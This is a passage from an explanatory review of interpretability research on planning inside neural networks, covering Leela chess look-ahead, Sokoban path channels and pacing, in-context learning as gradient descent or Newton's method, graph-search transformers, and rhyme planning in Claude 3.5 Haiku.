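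Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 45.6% it ends in checkmate. The network usually plays a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks.

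Look-ahead does not seem to fail in these positions, since the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used gave similar results. Patching the square of the third move had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles tested. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

This doesn't prove that look-ahead produced the correct answers in the middle layers. Most of the winning moves are checks or captures, and the early layers favour aggressive moves anyway. In the rook example, the sacrifice is also a capture, and its probability was already 72% after layer 4, well before the most important look-ahead head, which is in layer 12.

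Sandmann and colleagues tested this more directly on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still led after layer 13. They cut the connection from the third move's square to the first move's in the layer 12 head. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. Also cutting a backup connection in layer 13 raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. The earlier answer therefore depended on look-ahead in at least some of the puzzles. Both 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds, because the information may have other routes.

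To find out what displaces the winning moves, the researchers calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change an old Stockfish version's handwritten scores for features such as king safety and threats. The moves favoured at later layers did more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and less to attack.

Adding a fixed adjustment to the activations after layer 13 weakened this preference for safe play. The network then gave less weight to the opponent's threats and played the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 new ones but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

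The 71.7% figure overstates how many solutions the network had computed and then suppressed. In the general set, the adjustment recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that the network had not solved at any layer. Some of the gain must therefore come from bolder play in puzzles that reward it. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is still good evidence that a preference for safe play was suppressing answers the network had already reached.

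That preference may well be sensible in ordinary games, and the final layer as a whole improves play by about 600 rating points over the answer after layer 13. The training objective doesn't favour the mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the sacrifice. Most likely, the network applies a habit from common positions to rare ones where the habit fails.

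### Why depth is not an amount of search

The experiments with Leela show that information about a third move, and sometimes a fifth, influences its choice, but they don't measure how many lines it examines. If a player has 30 legal moves at every turn, following one line for three moves means examining three future positions, while following every possible line to the same depth means examining 30 + 900 + 27,000 = 27,930. Cruz selected puzzles with two lines, and Lin and colleagues construct one pathway for each move they decide to study, so neither number is a count of the options the network considers.

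Counting the layers involved can't replace counting how many moves the network looks ahead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines an eight-layer network at different skill levels with its weights fixed. At higher skill levels, the attention heads that matter most for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, tend to lie in deeper layers. A fork takes one move at every skill level, so the processing can move to deeper layers without the network looking further ahead.

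Forgotten puzzles create a different problem for estimates based on moves, which can understate how far Leela looks ahead. Someone who fitted planners of different depths to Leela's play would see it miss a checkmate on the third move and conclude that it had not looked that far. But in many of these puzzles, a probe can recover the checkmating move from inside the network, and patching that move's square changes the probability of the winning first move.

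Look-ahead that doesn't change a move isn't necessarily excess. The network runs the same layers on every position, and a connection that doesn't affect the move in one puzzle may decide it in another. In the solved puzzles, cutting the connection often makes the winning move much less likely, so the network needs at least some of its look-ahead there. To look for excess over the whole task, researchers could cut the look-ahead connections, have the network play complete games and check whether its rating falls. If the rating stayed the same, and no backup connection had taken over, the network would have been looking ahead more than that level of play required.

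## What planning has been found inside networks that play Sokoban?

Some networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, carry internal state from one step to the next, so researchers can make them wait before moving and see whether the extra computation helps them solve more puzzles. Researchers can't give the chess network extra time in this way because it runs the same 15 layers for every position.

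### A puzzle with moves that can't be undone

In Sokoban, a worker in a walled room has to push boxes onto target squares. The worker can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the puzzle becomes unsolvable if that corner isn't a target. A push can also cause problems later, for example by blocking the only way to another box. A player who works out the whole solution before moving therefore has a large advantage over one who makes whatever push looks best at the time.

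Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban using only reward, without giving them a search program or a model of the game's rules. The training puzzles had four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten board with walls around the edge. The version that later researchers have studied most has three layers and runs through the full stack three times before each move, with each pass called a tick. After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new, ordinary puzzles.

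Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time. To test whether extra time helped, they prevented trained networks from moving for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle. Success on a set of medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose internal state did not keep the layout of the board, showed no such gain.

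Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a network they trained themselves. It solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium puzzles with no idle steps and 81.3% with six. Adding more than six did not improve the result further.

If a network solves more puzzles when given extra time before it moves, that suggests planning, but there are other possible explanations. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, the research organization FAR AI's post about this work, asked whether the network might be using the time to analyse the current position more elaborately, as a deeper network would, without looking ahead. Counting solved puzzles can't distinguish this from planning.

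### Reading the plan off the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design and looked for plans in its activations. They used two kinds of probe on each square. One predicted whether the worker would later step onto the square, and from which side. The other predicted whether the worker would push a box off it, and in which direction. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

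Each probe had just 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the picture of the board. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each planned push at the square where it will happen.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form chains that mostly connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these chains develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow during the same tick. In one puzzle, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the worker off from another box. A few ticks later, they led it along a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other puzzles, two chains first ended at the same target, and then one moved to a different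 target.

Bush and colleagues compare this process to a bidirectional search that extends many paths in parallel from both the start and the goal. The comparison rests on selected examples, many from puzzles designed to make the plans easy to see, so it doesn't show how often the network successfully revises a bad plan. In one puzzle that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, the network never resolves such a conflict and keeps steering two boxes towards the same target.

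There is broader evidence that the plans improve with time. Bush and colleagues held the worker still for five steps in each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes predicted later moves more accurately over those ticks. This partly answers the commenter, because the extra time improves the network's information about future moves in particular.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used probes that could predict pushes about 50 steps ahead. They also found a similar plan in a network without recurrence, where a probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. That network keeps no state between moves, so it must recompute its plan at every step.

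### Changing the plan

To test whether the network's moves depend on these plans, Bush and colleagues designed 400 puzzles, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the worker in half of the puzzles and for a box in the other half. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers changed its activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to add an arrow pointing along the long route.

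When the choice concerned the worker's own path, changing a layer made the network take the long route and solve the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 28% to 34%. When the choice concerned a box's path, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. In the examples, the rest of the arrows also rearranged to fit the new route, which suggests that the changes affected the plan and not just the next move.

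Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more additional puzzles it solved when made to wait. One would expect this if the network uses the plans to benefit from extra time, but it is weaker evidence than the interventions because many things improve together early in training.

### How the network builds a path

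A probe can find a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the planning process through the weights of the network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. The network has 1.29 million parameters and three layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

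Researchers classify 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover pushes about 10 to 50 steps away. Having both lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves into a short-term one.

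A path begins with high values next to a box or a target. Connections between channels then extend it by about one square each time a layer runs. For example, if the value for "right" is high on one square, one set of weights raises it on the next square to the right. Another set extends paths backward from the targets. The connections that let a path turn are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

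Walls contribute negative values. The same connections that extend a path carry these values back along it, which erases the path's last few squares and lets another branch grow. To check that this is how the network backtracks, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive. In one puzzle, the network then drew its path straight through a wall. In a test on 512 puzzles, the change prevented the erasure 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% of the time in short-term ones. They think the rate is lower in short-term channels partly because negative values there have other uses.

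One such use is choosing between paths. If one path leads down from a box and another leads right, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other on the box's square until only the stronger stays active. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes remained active.

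This comes closer to search in the strict sense than anything found in the chess network. The network generates several partial routes, and the suppression selects one based on their strength rather than their length. Short routes usually win because they are usually complete first. Taufeeque and colleagues set up the network's internal state with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

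Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its objective differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step. Whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on what counts as an explicitly represented objective. Paths start from targets and the network selects among them by strength, but this process is spread over many connections, and nobody has found where the network stores a score for each complete plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues checked whether a probe for expected reward detected separate values for different plans, and saw no such pattern.

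### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether path channels hold the plan by erasing what these channels carry over from one step to the next, while still letting them respond to the current board. The share of medium puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Most of the stored plan is therefore in the path channels, though some of what the network needs is elsewhere.

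Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the network's next move. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movements, compared with the 82.5% they got with the earlier probes. For the worker's movements, the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and the probes 20.7%. The worker channels matter only when the worker isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves where it was.

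Researchers also tested the explanation on larger puzzles. The network's last part fits only a ten-by-ten board, so they replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the final layer. The network solved 14 of 19 puzzles larger than any in its training in one fairly easy collection, but none in several harder collections. It could push boxes through a zigzag of corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but not on larger ones.

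The circuit explains this limit. The values along a path fade as it gets longer, because training never required the connections to sustain such long paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of another puzzle that it had previously managed only at 20 by 20. Larger multipliers could help further but sometimes trapped a path in a loop. Using the explanation to repair the failure tested it harder than checking that it fit the behaviour it was based on.

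Much of the network is still unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 channels. They also don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the worker by a single square sometimes changes the plan. They found similar channels and connections in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But all five networks share a design that suits Sokoban well because its layers preserve the layout of the board.

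### Moving in circles

When the network can move immediately, the worker often wanders before pushing any boxes. In one puzzle, it walks up and down several times, then solves the puzzle. If the network is first made to wait six steps, the worker goes directly to the first box and follows the same solution. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the wandering "pacing" and suggest that it gives the network more time to compute.

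Researchers counted cycles in a Sokoban-playing network's moves, where the worker returns to an earlier square with every box in the same place as before. They found 13,702 separate cycles in the medium-difficulty puzzles, most of which started within the first five steps. When they made the network wait six steps before moving, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

They also replaced each cycle with the same number of idle steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle began during the equally long stretch that followed. At least 60% of the time, the network then played exactly as it had before for 30 steps or more. Standing still therefore usually seems to have the same effect as walking in a cycle. The plan also improves faster during cycles. The accuracy score of a probe for box pushes rose by 1.40 percentage points per step in cycles, compared with 0.84 points at similar times in puzzles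 without them.

Some cycles probably have causes other than gaining time to plan. In a puzzle with one box and two equally good routes, the worker takes three steps right, comes back and goes left, which looks more like switching between two plans. A quarter of the early cycles also remain after the forced wait. The paper suggests that the network paces deliberately, but a probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle did poorly, so there is little evidence that the network represents when it is pacing.

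### Does training reward pacing?

In training, the network loses 0.1 points for every step, and gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle. Pacing therefore improves its score only if the extra computation gains more points than the extra steps lose.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of whether pacing increases the network's total reward. As training went from 100 million steps to 2 billion, the network's success rate on medium puzzles rose from 47.9% to 76.6%, and its average total reward rose from −0.98 to 4.52. That is about 0.19 points of reward for each additional percentage point of success. If six steps of pacing raised success by 4.7 percentage points, as six idle steps do, they would add about 0.9 points of reward, more than the 0.6 points deducted for taking them.

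However, the network was trained on the ordinary puzzles, and by the end of training it solved 99.3% of them. Solving all of them would raise the average reward by less than 0.2 points, so pacing for six steps in every puzzle would lose reward. Training also discounts rewards by 3% for each step of delay, so pacing would lose more than this estimate suggests. Training should therefore favour pacing only in the puzzles that need it. This reasoning depends on the penalty per step, which Guez and colleagues list as only 0.01. At that value, six steps of pacing would add only 0.06 points in penalties.

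The benefit of forced waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then kept growing on hard puzzles but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that forced waiting helped less because the network's heuristics had improved and it had become better at pacing when it needed time. But better heuristics alone could produce the same decline.

Reward can also favour too little computation. Without waiting, the network sometimes pushes the nearest boxes onto targets immediately and makes the puzzle unsolvable. In puzzles it solves only after waiting, it places the first three boxes later and the last one earlier than it would without waiting. But *Pacing Outside the Box* points out that acting greedily may still earn more reward on average if it solves most puzzles sooner and fails only a few.

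### What can be counted

Sokoban offers better units for measuring planning than chess did. Researchers can count the ticks of computation before a move, the squares in the decoded plan and the additional puzzles solved per extra step. On medium puzzles, the first six idle steps add 18 ticks and raise the share of puzzles solved by an average of about 0.8 percentage points per step. Ticks beyond those bring no further gain on average.

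None of these is a count of the options the network compares, because in one tick it can extend several paths and erase others in different parts of the board. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the number of idle steps each puzzle needed with the work done by A*, a standard search program that examines positions one at a time. The number of idle steps a puzzle needed tended to rise with the length of its shortest solution, but it was only weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine.

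They suggest that the network and A* use different heuristics. Another possible reason is the way the circuit builds paths. A path grows by a limited number of squares per tick, so a distant target takes longer to reach, but many branches can grow in parallel. The number of ticks would then depend more on how far the network has to plan than on how many alternatives it tries. Counting the path segments that appear in the channels and later vanish would be a closer measure of the amount of search.

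### Is pacing excess?

One possible baseline for a given puzzle is the fewest idle steps this network needs to solve it, and any computation beyond that would count as excess. The table shows how six idle steps changed the results on medium puzzles. The idle steps themselves do not reduce the reward.

| Result with six idle steps, compared with none | Share of puzzles |
| --- | --- |
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
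| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.3% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.5% |

In about a quarter of the puzzles, the wait helped the network find a solution or improve the one it had. In the half that the network solved equally well with and without the wait, all 18 extra ticks were excess by this baseline. But the baseline relies on hindsight, because to skip those ticks the network would have to know that its plan was already good enough. Extra time can also make the network fail. It solves one puzzle from outside the training set with up to 16 idle steps but fails with 32 or more, while another puzzle takes 128 idle steps to solve.

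These figures describe waits that the researchers imposed. The network's own pacing is more selective, and most of it disappears when the network gets the time in another way, so a large part of it is probably useful. A direct test would let the worker complete its cycle and then reset the network's internal state to its state before the cycle, which would leave the board unchanged but erase the computation. If the network then failed puzzles that it normally solves, that would mean it needed the extra ticks, while unchanged results would mean the cycle was excess.

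All pacing is excess when measured in moves, since the shortest solution to a Sokoban puzzle never returns to an earlier position. Whether pacing is also excess computation depends on which other networks could perform as well. The network without recurrence can't gain anything from pacing, because it starts afresh at every step. But it can't serve as a baseline for equal performance, because it solves only 59.4% of medium puzzles, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

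Guez and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with nine different layers that run once per move, instead of three layers that run three times. When both designs trained on medium puzzles, the nine-layer network solved 94% and the three-layer network 91.5%, so a network can play at that level without repeating layers within a move. But the nine-layer network also keeps its state between moves, so it could still gain time by pacing. Whether it does can't be determined from its score alone.

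## What optimization do small transformers learn on synthetic tasks?

Nobody knows the minimum computation needed to play Sokoban well, so researchers could compare the network only with itself and with other networks. For simpler tasks, such as fitting a line to points or finding a route through a tree, the best methods are well understood. Researchers have trained small transformers on these tasks and checked how closely the layers follow the steps of a known method.

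### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they study it in small networks using prompts made of number pairs, x and y, that follow a hidden rule y = w × x. Each prompt ends with an x whose y the network must predict. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the network has to infer it from the examples. The method of least squares picks the w that gives the smallest total squared error on those examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) uses it as the benchmark because no method has a lower expected error when the examples contain no noise.

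Gradient descent approaches the same answer gradually. It starts with a guess for w and repeatedly changes it:

change in w = −(η / N) × sum over examples of (w × x − y) × x

Here N is the number of examples, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and ends with x = 3. The hidden w is 2, so the right answer is 6. If w starts at 0, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its x and adding the results gives −10. With η = 0.2, the first step raises w by (0.2/2) × 10 = 1, which raises the prediction from 0 to 3. A second step raises w to 1.5 and a third to 1.75.

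von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can make the same prediction without ever writing down w. Their layer is linear, which means that it leaves out the softmax, a rescaling step in standard attention. It multiplies each example's x by the final x, uses the result to weight that example's y, and adds everything up:

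0.1 × ((1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

This is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent from w = 0, and further layers can carry out further steps. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) built a similar update into a standard transformer. Their version needs nine successive operations, each taking one layer, for one step on one example.

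The same arithmetic can be described more simply as an average of known answers, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. It doesn't compare candidate values of w, so it isn't search in the strict sense. A network that repeats this arithmetic over many layers improves a single guess.

### Do trained networks find this method?

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten unknowns and ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. Averaging the constructed weights with rescaled trained weights produced a layer that worked equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the trained layer and the gradient step rose at the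 same rate. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains the match by proving that one gradient step gives the lowest possible training error for this kind of layer.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. GD++, a variant of gradient descent, matched them much more closely. Before each step, it shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. The number of layers can also overstate the number of steps. When each x and its y were at separate positions in the prompt, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, apparently because it needed the first layer to join them.

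All these networks had been trained directly to learn from examples. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, where a hidden rule turned each item into the next. The first layer joined neighbouring items into pairs that the later layers could learn from. Standard transformers with three and seven layers predicted about as well as three and seven steps, respectively, of a method the researchers had derived on paper. They had tuned that method to predict well, not to imitate the networks. In a simplified six-layer network, a formula with 16 adjustable numbers per attention head could replace the usual 3,200 with almost no loss in performance.

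The researchers call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. Its inner objective is the squared error on the sequence so far, which is close to the training objective. The evidence is strongest for the single-layer networks, whose weights match the theory. For the standard transformers, the evidence is mainly similar errors and probes that decoded the next item more accurately at each successive layer.

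The networks also applied this procedure to a task it didn't suit. On ordinary regression problems, the first layer still joined every item to its neighbour. With ten examples, this produces ten genuine pairs and nine false ones, each linking a y to the unrelated x after it. The networks still learned from the examples, but less well than they could have, and their error rose before it fell.

### Faster than gradient descent

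A rival account holds that deeper networks learn something closer to Newton's method. For a single unknown, least squares divides the sum of x × y by the sum of x². In the earlier prompt that is 10/5 = 2. Newton's method replaces the division with an estimate M of 1/5, which it improves by the rule

new M = 2M − 5M²

When M starts at 0.1, the estimate of w starts at 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same value gradient descent reached after its first step.

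| Further updates | w by gradient descent | w by Newton's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the error with each update, while Newton's method squares the relative error. Gradient descent would need 15 further updates to get as close as Newton's method does in four.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression problems with 20 unknowns. They took a provisional prediction after every layer and found how many steps of gradient descent, and how many of Newton's method, matched it best. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient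 descent steps. On problems whose inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, measured by variance, gradient descent took about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. Their construction would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, but the trained network works about as well with 12, so the construction can't serve as a task baseline.

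The two accounts differ less than their titles suggest. The 2022 experiments had already shown deeper networks outpacing plain gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. They claim only that the network approximates some method of this faster kind. The best-fitting method also depends on the network's depth. Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close, while networks with eight or more layers matched least squares.

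### Do language models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that none of this describes a language model trained on ordinary text. One problem is that the 2022 construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the main matrices to zero in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, and the real model's matrices are nowhere near that sparse.

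The order of the examples affects what language models learn in context, but it can't affect gradient descent on a batch, which averages over the examples. On a news classification task, Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders and found that LLaMa-7B's in-context predictions varied differently from those of a copy trained on the same examples. Across several datasets, the two ways of learning also changed the model's output probabilities differently.

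This is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to training the model, or an obvious part of it, by gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against the idea that some layers improve an internal guess step by step, because each position in a language model can draw only on earlier ones. Even a stack of layers that act like gradient descent steps could therefore depend on the order of the examples.

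Later research has extended the theory to more tasks and more realistic components. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers can approximate faster methods such as Newton's for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with standard softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a form of gradient descent. Neither paper closes the gap that Shen and colleagues identified between training on regression problems and training on text. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

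### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Finding a path takes a series of discrete steps, which are easier to count than improvements to a guess. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network to find paths in trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, then names a goal and the root, and the network writes out the path from root to goal. It found the correct path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

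The network finds the path from the root of a tree to a goal node by working backwards from the goal, where each node has only one parent to move to, whereas a path from the root may branch at every node. Its first layer attaches the name of each node's parent to that node, and each later layer can climb one level, so a single forward pass can take at most five steps. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to have reached. The network kept nearly all its accuracy on paths of up to five steps.

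For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions in the prompt that hold no other useful information, then joins them to the path from the goal. If that isn't enough, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own, which is a reasonable heuristic because a distant goal can't be reached through a childless node.

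The climb involves no choice between routes, so most of what this network does isn't search, even though the task looks as if it needs search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same strategy in a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. The network first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it, using written steps in place of layers.

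### Searching larger graphs

In a general graph, several connections can lead into the same point, so working backwards from the goal still requires choosing between paths. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* examines six-layer transformers that are given a graph with one-way connections, a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

The networks learn to keep a list for each point, all in parallel, of the other points reachable from it. If point 1's list includes 3 and point 3's list includes 5, the next layer can add 5 to point 1's list. The distance covered can double with each layer, so five layers can cover 32 steps. The researchers found an unbroken chain of such merges in almost all the examples they tested on well-trained networks, but found none in an untrained network. This is closer to search than the climb is, because the network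 has to pick the next point based on whether it leads to the goal. But it works out the alternatives all at once instead of trying them one by one.

Random graphs make poor training data for this method because they seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead. A network trained on them did badly at five steps, while one trained on an even mix of distances was nearly perfect. But on larger graphs, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the networks larger did not help.

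A shortage of layers doesn't explain this. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that the number of layers needed to decide whether points in a graph are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

### Reading imagined boards

The experiments on trees and graphs began with a guess about the algorithm, but another team tried to read a network's internal predictions of future states directly, without knowing how it computed them. They trained a recurrent network on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, to predict how many cells would be alive after a few turns. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the starting board from the network's encoding of it. They then applied the decoder to the network's later internal states, hoping that the network stored future boards in the same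 format. A second training signal pushed the decoder to produce realistic boards.

The decoder worked fairly well. Its boards had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones, although it had never seen the network's later states paired with the right boards. But the Game of Life offers no choices, so this tested whether the technique could read a simulation rather than a plan. On a chess network modelled on AlphaZero, the same technique produced boards with pieces added or missing, and only occasionally a legal queen move.

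The team doubted that the method would scale. A network has to record the exact position of every piece when it reads the board, but it might plan in broader terms, such as attacking on one side. A decoder trained on full boards can't show such a plan, so the failure on chess doesn't rule out planning.

The Game of Life experiments also varied the number of steps the network ran. With four network steps for two turns of the game, the correlation was 0.73, the lowest of any setting. The extra steps might have repeated a board, represented something between two boards or done nothing useful, but an average correlation can't show which.

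### Steps used and steps needed

None of these studies measures, for each problem, both how many steps the network ran and the fewest it needed. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* comes closest. It checks whether each merge joined the largest lists available at that layer, and attributes the notable share that did not to spare capacity. The longest searches in training covered 20 steps, which five rounds of doubling can handle, and the network had six layers. It could therefore use more rounds than necessary, and training did not reward using fewer.

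Even the minimum number of layers needed depends on the method. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, the distance covered triples with each layer, so three layers could cover 20 steps.

Networks with spare layers did not search much further than training required. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more, although networks of the same size learned to handle 20. Ye and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale: one-layer networks can handle distances of up to three, but those trained only on distances of up to two failed at three.

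Regression offers a sharper test, because with noisy examples it is possible to optimize too much. Fitting the noise lowers the error on the examples and makes new predictions worse. The best method, ridge regression, pulls w towards zero:

w = sum of x × y / (sum of x² + noise variance / variance of w)

If the noise in the earlier prompt had the same variance as w, the best estimate would be 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67, instead of 2. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances and trained networks large enough to fit the examples exactly. At every setting, the networks' predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the correct amount of pull toward zero, so the networks fit the examples less closely than they could have when a looser fit gave a lower training loss. Fu and colleagues found that predictions improved more slowly in the last layers of a network trained on noiseless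 data, and suggest that training did little to reward further precision once the error was tiny.

The networks probably do work they don't need on individual problems. In the tree network, disrupting the stored partial paths had no effect when the goal was at most four steps away. The early layers can't yet determine how far away the goal is, so they probably build those paths for every tree. The paths are unnecessary when the goal is close, but disrupting them substantially hurt performance when it was more than five steps away. Across all the trees in training, building them is therefore part of what the task requires of a six-layer network.

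## What planning has been found inside language models?

Researchers knew which methods would solve the tree and graph tasks, but nobody has a list of the methods a language model could use to write ordinary text. They have therefore looked for planning in small tasks where an early choice has to fit a later one. In rhyming verse, for example, the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier word and make sense after the words before it.

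### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise by starting a sensible line and only looking for a word that rhymed and fit when it reached the end.

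To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude that process information within each position. This network uses 30 million features. Each is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers then calculated which features strengthened which others in producing a given word. Because these calculations describe the second network, they checked the main results by changing features in Claude itself.

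At the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made that word more likely seven words later. They also strengthened features for comparisons at the word "like", in the middle of the line, which helped set up a phrase that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

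The researchers also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it normally wrote about the peaceful night, but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

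This is good evidence of look-ahead, because a representation of a later word influences the choice of earlier ones. There is less evidence of search. The model has at least two candidates and ends up with one, but the experiments don't show whether it evaluates a line for each and picks the better one or just uses the stronger candidate.

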